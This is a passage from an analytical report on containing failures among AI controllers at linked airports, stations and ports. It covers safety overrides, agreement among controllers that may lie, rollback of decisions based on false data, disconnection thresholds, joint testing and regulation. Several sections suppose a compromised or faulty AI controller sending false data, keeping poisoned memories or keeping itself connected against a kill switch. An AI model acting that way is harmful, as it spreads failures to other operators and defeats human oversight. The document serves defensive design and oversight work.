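A breaker responds to missing answers but doesn't detect wrong ones. The false 4,500 arrives on time, so the breaker stays closed unless S also counts rejected messages as failures. S also can't infer conditions at A from an open breaker. Passengers may still be on their way, so S has to treat their number as unknown and plan from the timetable rather than assume it is zero.

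A circuit breaker should test a connection with a simple request that is known to work. At NATS in 2023, every reconnection was in effect a test, and every test failed because the same flight plan was first in the queue. A circuit breaker that tested with the next waiting message would have stayed open all morning. A message that has failed two or three times should go to staff.

### Agreement when one site may be lying

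Sites sometimes have to agree on a single fact, such as when airport A will reopen. If airport B expects 14:00 and station S expects 15:00, B sends flights to A an hour before S has trains for the passengers. A faulty or compromised controller can cause this by sending its peers different times.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when up to f of them may lie and members cannot prove to one another what a third member told them. The group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one liar and seven to tolerate two.

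Three controllers are too few to tolerate one that sends false data. Suppose controller A tells controller B that its site will reopen at 14:00, but controller S tells B that A said 15:00. Either A sent different times to B and S, or S is misreporting what A sent. B can't tell which, so it can't safely choose a time.

With P as a fourth member, B, S and P send one another the time they received from A, and each takes the majority. If S is faulty and reports 15:00, B has 14:00 from A and P but 15:00 from S, so it correctly chooses 14:00, as does P. If A is faulty and sends 15:00 to S but 14:00 to B and P, all three end up with the same three reports and choose 14:00. If A sends three different times, there is no majority, and they all use a default agreed in advance.

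Without signatures, tolerating one site that sends false messages takes at least four sites, which is how many the region has. With signatures, three are enough, because S cannot forge a message from A. If A sends different times to B and S, they can compare the two signed messages and identify A as the faulty site.

Sites can agree on something false. If site A tells all the others that it will reopen at 14:00 but reopens at 16:00, they will have agreed on the wrong time. The agreement method suits shared decisions, such as which site restarts first, but it does not replace direct checks, such as counting the passengers in the walkway.

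A shared fault breaks the assumption that no more than f members are wrong. In the dependency map above, A, S and P use the same model supplier. If that model misreads a wind report, three of the four controllers give the same wrong answer and outvote B, the only correct one. Tolerating three faulty members would take ten sites, and even ten would fail if the added sites used the same model. The region should therefore give one vote to each independent fault domain instead of each site, which may leave it with only two votes.

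### A simple controller that can overrule the AI

Nobody can test an AI planner in every situation. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, reduces this risk by adding two simpler parts, a safety controller and a switch. The safety controller performs less well than the planner but is simple enough for engineers to verify. The switch monitors the equipment and hands control to the safety controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

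Suppose a crane trolley at port P moves at 4 metres per second and can slow down by 0.8 metres per second every second. It needs 4² ÷ (2 × 0.8), or 10 metres, to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the trolley travels another 2 metres first. The switch must therefore take over by the time an obstacle is 12 metres away, whatever the AI has ordered.

The switch needs only the speed and the distance, so it doesn't have to evaluate the AI's plan or identify whether a bad command came from a fault, a false message or an attacker. It must get these measurements from its own sensors, because a false reading that reached both the AI and the switch would defeat the arrangement. The switch and the safety controller should also run on computers that the AI cannot change.

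The early demonstrations controlled laboratory equipment, such as a pendulum that a computer kept balanced upright. They support using Simplex for a crane, whose movement engineers can describe in a few equations, but they are much weaker evidence for using it for a whole airport. A crane is safe when it stops, but an aircraft in the air has to land somewhere, and station S can push a crowd back into A by closing its platforms.

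NATS's system in 2023 was also designed to put safety before service, and it did maintain safety. But its only fallback was manual data entry. A site controller needs a reduced automatic mode between the full AI and manual work, such as a fixed timetable that doesn't depend on forecasts.

### Undoing what a bad message caused

If S discovers at 10:20 that the 4,500 was false, it also has to find every decision that relied on the figure. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that does this for AI agents. It logs each action and maps which actions depend on which others. When an action fails, the system follows the map to the dependent actions and has those agents undo their work or plan again. In the region, it would trace the false figure to the extra train at S, the slot that P lost and P's revised yard plan, and leave everything else alone.

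SAFEFLOW also gives every source and agent a level of trust. An agent may read information from a less trusted source but may not act on it until a separate verifier approves it. S could apply this rule to A's unconfirmed forecasts.

Li and colleagues tested SAFEFLOW with ten AI models on their own benchmark. In 332 scenarios with misleading web pages, apps and screens, the models took unsafe actions in 56–79% of cases without SAFEFLOW and in none with it. In another 25 scenarios, two to five agents competed for shared resources such as a document. The models completed 0 to 5 of these without SAFEFLOW and 15 to 25 with it.

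Other researchers need to confirm the drop to zero on the designers' own benchmark, although the system also stopped every harmful request on another group's benchmark. Neither result provides much evidence about rollback. The designers attribute the improvement in the shared-resource scenarios to locks and scheduling, which prevent conflicts from arising, and they do not report how the agents perform with only the rollback removed. Xing and Lin still list rollback to a safe earlier state as an open research problem for groups of agents.

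The design also makes sites depend on shared components. In the tests, one AI model did all the verifying, and one set of locks controlled access to the shared resources. If four sites relied on the same verifier, an error in it could let a false message through to all of them. If the locks failed, all four might have to wait.

Rollback works best on plans nobody has carried out yet. S can cancel an extra train still waiting at the platform and give the slot back to P. Once the train has left, S can only find P another slot, and the containers will be late.

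## When should a site disconnect, and when should it reconnect?

A site can reject one bad message and still accept the next one from the same peer. Disconnecting from the peer protects the site better, but it also stops the good messages. The costs, probabilities and thresholds below are invented to show how the choice works. The outages are real, but none involved a site controller, so applying their findings to site controllers is an inference.

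### A threshold for disconnecting

Suppose disconnecting causes a loss of 1 unit, a failure that spreads through the link causes a loss of 20, and disconnecting reliably prevents the spread. If the chance of spread is p, staying connected causes an average loss of 20p. Disconnecting therefore causes the smaller loss when p is above 1/20, or 5%.

With a threshold this low, most disconnections will be false alarms. Suppose an attacker compromises a peer on one day in 1,000, and the failure always spreads if nobody acts. An alarm detects 90% of these compromises but also goes off on 1% of normal days. Over 100,000 days, it gives 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% are correct. That is still above the 5% threshold, so the site should disconnect every time the alarm goes off. Staff who don't expect so many false alarms may start to ignore it.

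Disconnection may also fail, for example because staff missed a link. If it prevents the spread with probability e, the threshold becomes 1/(20e). At e = 0.5 the threshold is 10%, so the 8% alarm no longer justifies disconnecting without further evidence. But e falls as the failure spreads, so waiting for that evidence makes disconnection less likely to work. Maersk disconnected its network too late in 2017 to prevent most of the damage.

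If disconnecting also harms peers by an amount h, the threshold rises to (1 + h)/(20e). With h = 3 and e = 0.5, the threshold is 40%.

An operator that counts only its own losses will disconnect either too late or too soon. Suppose airport A is compromised, and only 4 of the 20 units of damage would fall on A itself. A would wait to disconnect until the chance of spread reached 25%, although disconnecting at 5% would be best for the region as a whole. A healthy site that ignores h would disconnect too soon.

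### When airport A closes

If airport A closes, airport B can take only five of A's 40 arrivals an hour, so the other 35 should wait at their departure airports.

That works only for flights that have not taken off. If the average flight to A lasts two hours, 80 aircraft are already on their way there when A closes without warning. B can take ten of them over those two hours, and the other 70 have to turn back or land outside the region. When Heathrow closed in March 2025, Gatwick accepted some of its flights and others went as far as Frankfurt, according to Fortune (2025).

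If A can give two hours' notice, all 80 aircraft land there before it closes. A precautionary closure therefore does much less harm if staff can safely delay it.

Diverted flights can also overwhelm the airport that receives them. On 29 October 2011, bad weather and equipment problems around New York sent 28 flights to Bradley airport in Connecticut, which had only 23 gates. Passengers were stuck on planes there, some for more than seven hours, according to an Associated Press report carried by New Jersey 101.5. A snowstorm had cut Bradley's power several times, so crews struggled to refuel and de-ice planes, and the planes that could not leave blocked the gates.

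Each airline chose where to divert its own flights and knew only about those diversions. The head of the FAA said nobody, including air traffic controllers, had the complete picture. His agency proposed a shared web page where airports could post their current condition. AI controllers at each site could exchange this information automatically, but an airport that has cut its data links can no longer report that it is full.

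### Limits on departures

Holding flights at their departure airports is the transport equivalent of load shedding, because it cuts demand before the traffic reaches the part of the network that cannot handle it. An airport that refuses arrivals still cannot stop flights from leaving other airports. In Europe, the air traffic service and Eurocontrol's Network Manager agree on an hourly limit, and the Network Manager announces it to airlines and airports.

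After the British flight planning system failed at 08:32 on 28 August 2023, NATS limited air traffic in steps. The first limit, at 11:00, allowed 360 flights an hour in British airspace, which NATS put at about 75% of expected demand. The limit fell to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. NATS began with a mild limit because it still had four hours of stored flight plans, but these became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and times. Staff considered separate limits for smaller areas but decided that so many would be too hard to manage.

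These limits cover only departures from 44 European and neighbouring states, according to NATS, so they cannot hold a flight in New York. If eight of A's 40 hourly arrivals came from outside that area, B's five places would not be enough for those eight alone.

A delayed flight still has to operate later unless the airline cancels it, unlike most demand cut by load shedding. Suppose A closes for three hours, with enough notice that 105 flights wait elsewhere. If A can handle 45 arrivals an hour when it reopens, and 40 are again scheduled each hour, clearing the backlog takes 21 hours.

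### Who or what should disconnect the site?

| Method | Speed | False alarms | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Seconds or less | The site disconnects every time | Rests with whoever set the limits, perhaps years earlier |
| Human decision | Minutes or hours | Staff can check other evidence first | Rests with the person in charge |
| Automatic, with human reversal | Seconds to leave, minutes to return | Short, if somebody is on duty | Divided between those two people |

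In 2023, the British software shut itself down in about 20 seconds, but the first limit on flights took effect almost two and a half hours later. NATS contacted Eurocontrol at 10:43 and the Network Manager announced the limit two minutes later, so most of the delay came before that contact. People were also slow to recognise the scale of the 2026 failure.

Human decisions also depend on reaching someone with the authority to make them. On the night of the Heathrow fire, the chief executive's phone was on silent and he slept until 06:45, Calder reports in The Independent. His deputy closed the airport at 01:15, less than two hours after the fire began, according to Taylor's *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown*. Ruth Kelly, who led the airport's review, said in Heathrow's *Kelly Review published* (2025) that other choices on the day would not have materially changed the outcome. Having somebody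 else with the authority to decide evidently helped. NATS had no single person in charge of the whole incident in 2023, and the CAA review lists this among the reasons the repair took so long.

Automatic disconnection is fast, but it can cause new problems, as the early trips in Spain did. Attackers can also exploit it, because anyone who can set off the alarm can disconnect the site.

False alarms do less harm if staff can quickly reconnect the site. Suppose an hour without the link does 1 unit of harm, and staff can recognise a false alarm and reconnect within six minutes. A false alarm then does about 0.1 units of harm, and disconnecting is worthwhile even when the chance of spread is as low as 0.5%.

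Software should be able to cut a site's data links at once, but a named person should decide whether to close the site to traffic, because a flight that has diverted to Frankfurt and landed cannot simply be recalled. Equipment such as a crane still needs an automatic stop when someone is in danger. The switch that cuts the data links must be outside the AI's control, or a compromised controller could keep itself connected.

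### Different thresholds for leaving and rejoining

Suppose station S disconnects from A when more than 5% of A's messages fail its checks, and reconnects when the figure drops below 5%. If the figure alternates between 4% and 6%, S keeps switching, and each switch changes its train plan, which disrupts port P. S can avoid this by disconnecting at 5% and reconnecting only after the figure has stayed below 1% for half an hour. S still needs messages to measure while it is disconnected, so it should keep receiving them on a separate computer that cannot change the train plan.

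A badly chosen rule for disconnecting can interact with another system's rule for retrying. This happened on 10 July 2024, when about 1,500 MW of data centres disconnected from the grid in the eastern United States. According to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American power grids, a device failed on a power line. Automatic equipment at the two ends kept trying to switch the line back on, causing six brief faults in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each fault correctly.

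Many data centres count voltage disturbances. They typically switch to backup power after three disturbances in a minute and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. In one case, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third disturbance and did not return for hours. Similarly, if A's controller tries three times to restore a link, S might count three failures and disconnect for the day.

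When one group of sites disconnects, it can also cause others to disconnect. On 22 July 2026, a line fault in Northern Virginia led data centres using 2,970 MW to switch to backup power, according to PJM, which runs the regional grid. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW of demand disconnected in response. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two figures. The grid stayed up, and operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. A PJM official said the data centres were "too sensitive" and should have stayed connected.

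### How many sites can leave at once?

Suppose a larger region has ten airports, each with 40 arrivals an hour and room for five more. If one closes, the other nine have 45 free places for its 40 flights. If two close, 80 flights compete for 40 places. In general, if n airports each handle T flights an hour and have room for s more, the number that can close is at most:

ns/(T + s)

Here the ratio is 50/45, or about 1.1, so the region can lose one airport but not two. To survive the loss of two, the region would need room for ten extra flights at each airport. The formula assumes that any flight can use any airport, so the real limit is probably lower.

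If all ten controllers have the same threshold for disconnecting, one false warning could make them disconnect at once. Different thresholds or short random delays would spread out the disconnections, and a coordinator could limit how many airports close as a precaution. But waiting for its permission is dangerous when a compromise is spreading.

One compromise is to let any site cut its data links at once, but require it to consult the coordinator before closing to traffic, unless people are in immediate danger. Even with this rule, if all ten airports went to the last stage of the isolation plan and each accepted 12 arrivals an hour, they could handle only 120 flights an hour instead of 400, and the coordinator would have to hold back the other 280.

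### What staff can run by hand

How long a site can stay disconnected depends on its fallback mode. Figures from three outages give an idea of how much work remains possible, though they measure different things.

| Outage | Fallback | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| British flight plans, August 2023 | Staff typed in plans | About 60 of 800 an hour, or 7.5% |
| British upper airspace, December 2013 | Controllers kept the night-time layout | 5 of the usual 20–25 daytime sectors |
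| Brussels check-in, September 2025 | Staff checked passengers in by hand | About half of Sunday's flights |

In the second case, the system that sets up controllers' communications panels failed overnight (NATS, 2014). Controllers could still speak to aircraft, but they could not open the extra sectors needed for daytime traffic. The German broadcaster DW reported that Brussels airport cancelled half of its flights that Sunday.

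When a site switches to manual work, traffic can fall much less than the processing rate. In 2023, manual entry ran at 7.5% of the normal rate, but about 75% of the day's planned flights still operated, according to NATS. Stored flight plans helped, and the failure affected only part of the day.

A larger manual reserve is expensive. NATS told the CAA's review panel that reaching 80% of the automatic system's capacity would take about 200 more staff, working around the clock for the busiest seven months. This would cost £10.75 million a year and lead to more typing errors. The 2023 failure probably cost £75–100 million, so the reserve would have to prevent one such failure every seven to nine years to pay for itself.

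The panel agreed that this was not justified, but asked NATS to look for other ways to keep more flights moving. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) lists that recommendation as complete. In the failure of September 2026, NATS again handled about three-quarters of the expected flights. The faults were different, so the result does not show whether the new arrangements helped. The extra typists would probably have helped little then, because they would have entered their data into the NAS, the system that failed.

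Staff also need practice. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, by CISA and other American agencies, advises operators to practise manual control and routinely test backups and standby systems. In 2023, staff at NATS's Prestwick centre had terminals for entering flight data but had not been trained to enter complete flight plans. Keeping system experts on site at all times would have required more engineers, and NATS doubted that these extra engineers could maintain their expertise, because project work would not be their main job.

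No one has measured how quickly staff would lose these skills at a site run by AI. If airport A switches off the AI for one night a month and two of the nine people who cover its manual positions work that shift, each person practises only once every four and a half months on average. Short weekly sessions, or a few flights for staff to arrange by hand each day, would keep more of them in practice.

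### Reconnecting safely

**Staff should confirm the cause before reconnecting.** If it was a fault, identifying and removing the trigger may be enough. In 2023, engineers set aside the flight plan that had stopped the software and restarted automatic processing before they understood why this valid plan had caused the failure. After a compromise, staff need to know how the attacker got in and whether they still have access. In 2025, Collins rebuilt its systems while the attackers still had access. If staff can't tell whether a failure is a fault or a compromise, they should treat it as a compromise.

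**Restoring an AI controller to a clean state** means restoring its model, settings, standing instructions and any memory it keeps between tasks. Suppose A's controller received and stored a false notice on Tuesday morning that S is closed. Reinstalling the software would not remove the notice if the memory stayed in place. Engineers should restore Monday's copy of the memory, and staff should then re-enter Tuesday's genuine changes from records they trust.

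A's peers may have stored the notice too. If B's controller still has it, it can send it back as soon as A reconnects. The equation fitted to groups of AI agents suggests an agent keeps such an error for about 40 rounds of messages on average, so waiting a few minutes will not clear it. All four sites should search their memories for it before A rejoins.

The order in which machines restart can also matter. In 2023, a database needed for the restart was on only one of two servers, and the restart would have failed if the other server had been started first.

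**Rejoin one link at a time.** If A restores two links together and the trouble returns, staff will not know which link caused it. A could use roughly the reverse of the order in which it disconnected:

| Link | What staff check before adding the next |
|---|---|
| Incoming flight data from the air traffic service | Do the flights match the lists arranged by telephone? |
| Flight lists from airlines | Do they match the aircraft that arrive? |
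| Passenger forecasts to S | Do they match the count in the walkway? |
| Information about free stands, exchanged with B | Do both airports' staff see the same number? |
| Cloud services and software updates | Does the controller still plan normally? |
| Remote access for suppliers | Is every login one that A approved? |

At first, A's controller should only suggest plans for staff to approve. It can regain its authority once its suggestions have been sound through at least one busy period.

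Traffic should also return gradually. NERC warns that large customers can cause problems on a grid if they reconnect too quickly, and advises grid operators to agree on a reconnection rate with them in advance. In 2023, NATS processed a test batch of flight plans at 13:26 and restored automatic processing at 14:27. It began easing the flight limits at 15:24 and lifted the last at 18:03, more than three and a half hours after the software was working again.

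**Staff should watch each restored link before adding the next.** If a remaining fault becomes visible at random about once an hour, staff have a 63% chance of seeing it within one hour and a 95% chance within three. Waiting three hours after each of the six links would take 18 hours, during which A would run below its normal capacity. Staff could wait less after restoring links that are easy to cut again, and keep the full three hours for links that could spread a failure to several sites.

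## How can containment be tested, and who answers for failures that cross operators?

Operators can test containment with simulations, deliberate faults, disconnection drills and mock attacks. Each method covers only part of the problem, and the worst cascades are too rare for any practical number of tests to reveal. Testing several sites together also means spending money to protect other companies, which the law only partly requires as of late 2026. The exercises, audit and laws below are real, but the probabilities and costs are invented. None of the tests involved a site controller.

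### Four kinds of test

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of linked sites | Harmful patterns between controllers that each work as designed | Anything the model leaves out |
| Fault injection | Whether a barrier stops a chosen fault | Faults nobody thought of trying |
| Live disconnection | Forgotten dependencies, and whether staff can manage by hand | Problems that appear only on a busy day or after several weeks |
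| Attack exercise | A route that an attacker could use | Routes the testers did not find |

A simulation of the invented region could connect copies of the four real controllers to simulated flights, trains and ships. It would probably have revealed the cycle in which three controllers request too many train slots and then none, because that cycle can occur even when every part works correctly. But each operator would have to lend an accurate copy of its controller, and some would regard that as giving away a trade secret.

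In fault injection, engineers break something on purpose. The streaming company Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to respond. Station S could run a milder test by feeding its controller a false passenger figure of 4,500 and checking that no more than one train is added. Engineers should normally start on a copy of the system, because a fault injected into the live one could spread.

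Live drills are harder to arrange. Thapa and colleagues note that infrastructure runs continuously, which leaves little time for testing, while much research on AI security assumes that people can examine a model offline and look inside it. They propose measuring, among other things, the time between detecting a problem and containing it. A drill can record this directly, and the figure would have been useful at Maersk, where disconnecting the network took more than two hours.

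CISA has published both the design and the findings of an attack exercise. In 2022, a large infrastructure organisation with several widely separated sites asked CISA to attack it. According to *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023), the testers got in with deceptive emails, moved from site to site and gained lasting access. The organisation did not respond when they then did things that should have set off alarms. A login requiring a second proof of identity kept them out of one sensitive system, and they ran out of time before reaching another.

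This test covered one organisation, and mainly its office network, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers could cross between separately owned ports. It does show that a company with good security on paper may not notice an intruder moving between its sites. Test results also go out of date. In May 2026, ACI EUROPE, the trade body for European airports, warned in its *Open Letter on the Emergence of “Mythos”-Class AI Cyber Capabilities* of AI systems that can find vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack on their own. An airport that kept out human testers last year can't assume it would keep out such a system.

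Exercises between operators usually test people rather than equipment. The largest recent one for transport was Cyber Europe 2026, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, organised on 10 and 11 June. Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* reports that about 5,000 experts took part, including some from Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes a scenario in which attackers compromised port logistics and navigation systems, and cargo and cross-border trains stopped moving. The scenario also included ransomware attacks on transport authorities and ticket sales.

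That scenario resembles a serious incident affecting port P and station S. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* reports that much of the work lay in getting the right information to the right people. An exercise like this can reveal that a port doesn't know whom to phone at the railway, but it can't test whether a firewall between them would stop an attack, because nobody attacks the real one.

### What 300 clean tests prove

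Suppose the four operators run 300 independent tests and no failure escapes from the site where it started. If the chance of escape in each test is p, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the operators can say with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n clean tests is 3/n.

Even at an escape rate of 1 per cent, a region with 50 serious faults a year could have an escape every second year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operators would need about 30,000 clean tests.

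The worst cascades are rarer than ordinary escapes, so a test programme may miss them entirely. If 1 failure in 1,000 spreads across the whole region, 300 tests have a 74% chance of missing this kind of cascade. If it also does 5,000 times as much damage as a contained failure, it accounts for about five-sixths of the region's expected damage.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real failures. If engineers ran 30 scenarios ten times each and repeats of each scenario gave nearly the same result, they have about 30 independent tests, and the upper limit is closer to 10%. A new version of the AI model makes the old results less relevant, though perhaps not worthless. Tests against faults, however many, also provide little evidence about attackers, who look for cases that the testers left out.

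Simulation can partly get around this. Engineers can divide a rare cascade into steps and start the simulator at each one. Suppose a failure at airport A overcrowds station S 1 time in 20, an overcrowded S stops the container trains 1 time in 10, and port P's yard then fills up 1 time in 50. Only 1 in 10,000 failures at A would lead to the whole chain, but about a thousand runs per step are enough for a rough estimate. The estimate depends on the simulator modelling crowded stations and full yards correctly, and it has the least real data for those conditions.

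### Estimating spread from ordinary outages

Power engineers also learn about rare cascades by studying the many small ones. Ian Dobson, an engineer at Iowa State University, set out the method in *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data With a Branching Process* (2012) and has since developed it with colleagues. It uses the times at which power lines failed, which American utilities already record.

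The method groups failures by time alone. A failure that occurs more than an hour after the previous one starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than about a minute between failures starts a new round. The average spread, λ in the branching model, is the number of failures after the first round divided by the total number of failures.

Suppose, using invented figures, that several years of records contain 230 first-round failures, followed by 40, 12, 5, 2 and 1 in later rounds. Later rounds account for 60 of the 290 failures, so λ, the average across all rounds, is about 0.21. But the rate rose over the first three rounds, from 0.17 further failures for each first-round failure to 0.30 for each second-round failure and 0.42 for each third-round failure. Dobson found a similar rise in real records, which suggests that a cascade becomes harder to stop once it is under way.

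The 60 later failures give a range for λ of roughly 0.16 to 0.26. With a tenth of the data, the range would be about 0.04 to 0.37, which is too wide to tell whether a new barrier had helped. A small region would therefore have to pool its records with other regions.

To do the same, transport operators would need:

- the start and end of every loss of service, including small ones, by clocks that agree
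- one definition of a failure, such as a closed platform or departures more than 30 minutes late on average
- the weather, and the state of shared power, networks and suppliers
- every precautionary closure, marked as such
- the version of the software and AI model in use at the time

The gaps would also have to be longer, because passengers take minutes or hours to fill a station. Operators might try 15 minutes between rounds and 12 hours between cascades, then check whether other values change the result much.

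American airlines already report how much of each delay they attribute to an aircraft that arrived late from its previous flight, and British railway staff separate the original delay from the delays it causes to other trains. Neither set of records covers ports or failures inside a site's control software.

As with the American flight delays, timing alone can't show whether one failure caused another, so the records have to include the weather. Records from sites run by people measure how well those people stopped trouble from spreading, and λ could be higher or lower once AI controllers make the decisions.

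### Why operators underpay for containment

Suppose a barrier at A would cost £2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of an escape from 10% to 2%. An escape costs the other operators £100 million and A another £5 million. The barrier saves the region an average of £8.4 million a year, but only £0.4 million of that goes to A, so a company that answers to its own shareholders won't buy it. NATS was in a similar position in September 2026, when others bore almost all the cost of its failure.

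Even the protection a site buys for itself can lose its value when its peers are unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) explained this in *Interdependent Security*, using an airline that screens its own bags but accepts transferred bags that others may not have screened. Say a site has a chance p of a failure of its own in a year, which would cost it L, and each unprotected peer passes on an equally costly failure with probability q. If a site can suffer the loss only once, and m peers are unprotected, protection is worth buying when it costs less than:

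pL(1 − q)ᵐ

If p is 10%, L is 20 and q is 20%, protection is worth 2.00 to a site when all three of its peers are protected, 1.60 when one is not, 1.28 when two are not and 1.02 when none is protected. If protection costs 1.50, a site has no reason to protect itself while the other three in the region are unprotected, but it has a reason to stay protected when all four are.

A regulator needs to get only two of the four sites to buy protection. Each remaining site then has only one unprotected peer, so protection is worth 1.60 to it, more than the 1.50 it costs. One of them buys it, and then the last one does too. If the regulator persuades only one site, the others still won't buy. Real operators don't know p and q this precisely, but the model gives regulators a reason to begin with a group of sites rather than with the most willing one.

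### Standards, exercises, liability and regulators

Shared standards are the cheapest remedy. If A, B, S and P agree on fixed message fields and on how to mark missing data, each can check the others' messages without special software. But operators can ignore a voluntary standard, and a mistake in a compulsory one would put the same wrong limit into every controller.

Joint exercises reveal gaps that no operator would find alone, and staff get to know the people they will have to phone during a failure. But the exercises don't fund repairs, and an operator can learn of weaknesses that mostly endanger other companies without fixing them.

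Britain's railways already assign financial liability for delays that spread from one operator to another. Staff trace delays of three minutes or more to the organisation responsible. Under Schedule 8 of their track contracts, the train companies and Network Rail, which runs the tracks, then pay one another at rates agreed in advance. A company whose broken-down train delays other companies' services pays Network Rail, which compensates those companies.

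That works because anyone can see a broken-down train. A false forecast that passed through three controllers is harder to trace, and in the example of the train slots no controller was faulty, so there was no one to charge. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also warn that delegating decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. A large cascade could bankrupt the company that caused it before it had paid. Operators who expect a bill may also be slower to admit a fault when their peers need to know about it.

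A single regulator for airports, stations and ports could order tests that no operator would pay for and collect every operator's outage records, but few regions have one. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority oversees NATS and the airports, the Office of Rail and Road oversees the railways, and neither regulates ports. Separate regulators could still agree to order one joint test.

Some power to require joint tests and shared records seems the most useful of these remedies, because the others depend on it. Nobody can establish liability without records or know whether a standard works without tests.

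### The rules in late 2026

Most of these rules apply to airports, railways and ports whether or not they use AI.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers airport and port operators, railway companies and air traffic control. They must manage risks to their networks, including those from suppliers, and limit the effect of incidents on their customers "and on other services". After a serious incident, they must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The early warning must state whether the incident could affect other countries. The authorities should then inform those countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, where appropriate. However, NIS2 doesn't require operators to test their systems together.

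**The critical-entities directive** covers other dangers, such as floods, sabotage and accidents, in 11 sectors that include transport. It goes furthest on dependencies, because an operator that its government has named as critical must assess how far other sectors depend on it and how far it depends on them, including across borders. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to name these operators. Each operator has nine months after being notified to finish its assessment, so many assessments may not be due until the spring of 2027.

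**The AI Act** treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as Sharma and Pursiainen explain. That list omits the airports, stations and ports that site controllers would manage. The Act refers separately to EU laws on aviation, railways and marine equipment, but mostly leaves the AI requirements to later rules under those laws. An AI system that regulates a town's heating may therefore face stricter duties under the Act than one that assigns aircraft to stands.

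The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have documentation, incident reports and human oversight, with limits, where appropriate, that the system cannot override. These systems must also withstand errors caused by interaction with other systems. But the Act assesses each system separately, so it would probably not catch three controllers that each work correctly but together overload a station. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

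In December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to understand the AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe way to fail. The guidance is for a single operator and its suppliers. Following it would make A less likely to send out false data, but it doesn't require A to find out what S does with the data.

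**British law** relies mainly on the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require large transport operators to protect the systems behind their own essential service and report incidents that seriously disrupt it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add data centres and IT service companies and let regulators designate critical suppliers, which would help when several airports share a supplier. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires airport, port and railway operators to cooperate and share information with the emergency services and local authorities, but this duty concerns emergencies rather than the design of control systems.

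| Rule | Binding? | Does it cover effects on other operators? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Yes, through national laws | Yes, but without joint tests |
| Critical-entities directive | Yes, for named operators | Yes, as part of the risk assessment |
| AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028 | In part, one AI system at a time |
| AI guidance from CISA and partners | No | Hardly |
| UK regulations of 2018 | Yes | Mainly the operator's own service |

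European aviation has a stricter rule. Under information-security requirements known as Part-IS, airports and air traffic services must identify links with other organisations that could expose both sides to risk. Of these rules, this one comes closest to addressing containment, but it applies only where aviation safety is at stake, so it would not cover a failure that strands passengers across a region without threatening safety.

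### What happened when an attack crossed borders

The attack on Collins Aerospace in September 2025 tested the duty to share information. The European Court of Auditors published its findings a year later in Special report 19/2026, *Detecting and responding to cybersecurity incidents*. None of the affected EU states had notified ENISA or the other member states, according to CNA's *Poor data sharing undermining EU cyber defences, auditors say*. The German article *Cyberattacke am BER* identifies the affected states as Germany, Belgium and Ireland.

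ENISA knew about the attack, since it publicly confirmed that ransomware was the cause. Anyone could see the queues, but other airports needed technical details, such as how the attackers got in and whether their own copies of the software were safe to use. A formal notice is one way to pass those details on quickly.

CNA reports that no EU member state has declared a "large-scale" incident since 2016, although the label officially covers any attack that affects at least two of them. The auditors partly blamed national security laws, which limit what governments may tell one another. Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the EU has still not formally defined how its two cyber networks, one for technical teams and one for crisis managers, work together. Two cross-border hubs meant to be part of a European alert system had not started work because of delays in buying equipment and services.

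Late legislation explains some of this. Germany had not yet put NIS2 into national law when the attack happened, and in July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland and three other countries to court over their delays. But Belgium's law had been in force for almost a year by the time of the attack. A legal duty to share evidently isn't enough if officials are unsure when it applies or see a risk in speaking first.

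The Commission has proposed making ENISA a hub for a shared picture of threats. EuRepoC, a group that tracks cyber incidents, observes in its *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) that the proposal assumes better operational mechanisms can close most of the gaps. The airport attack gives some reason to doubt this, because a hub can only combine what governments send it.

Between site controllers, an automatic message from A to S can arrive in a second. But if the plan for containing a compromise also relies on one government warning another, operators should expect that warning to come late or not at all, and should arrange direct contact with their peers in advance.

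### AI agents that work across organisations

Reid and colleagues, in their report of August 2026 for the Australian government, ask who is able to act when AI agents cause trouble together. They sort deployments by the least amount of governance that all the agents have in common:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations keep their own agents but accept common rules.
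- In open environments, agents deal with strangers, and no authority covers them all.

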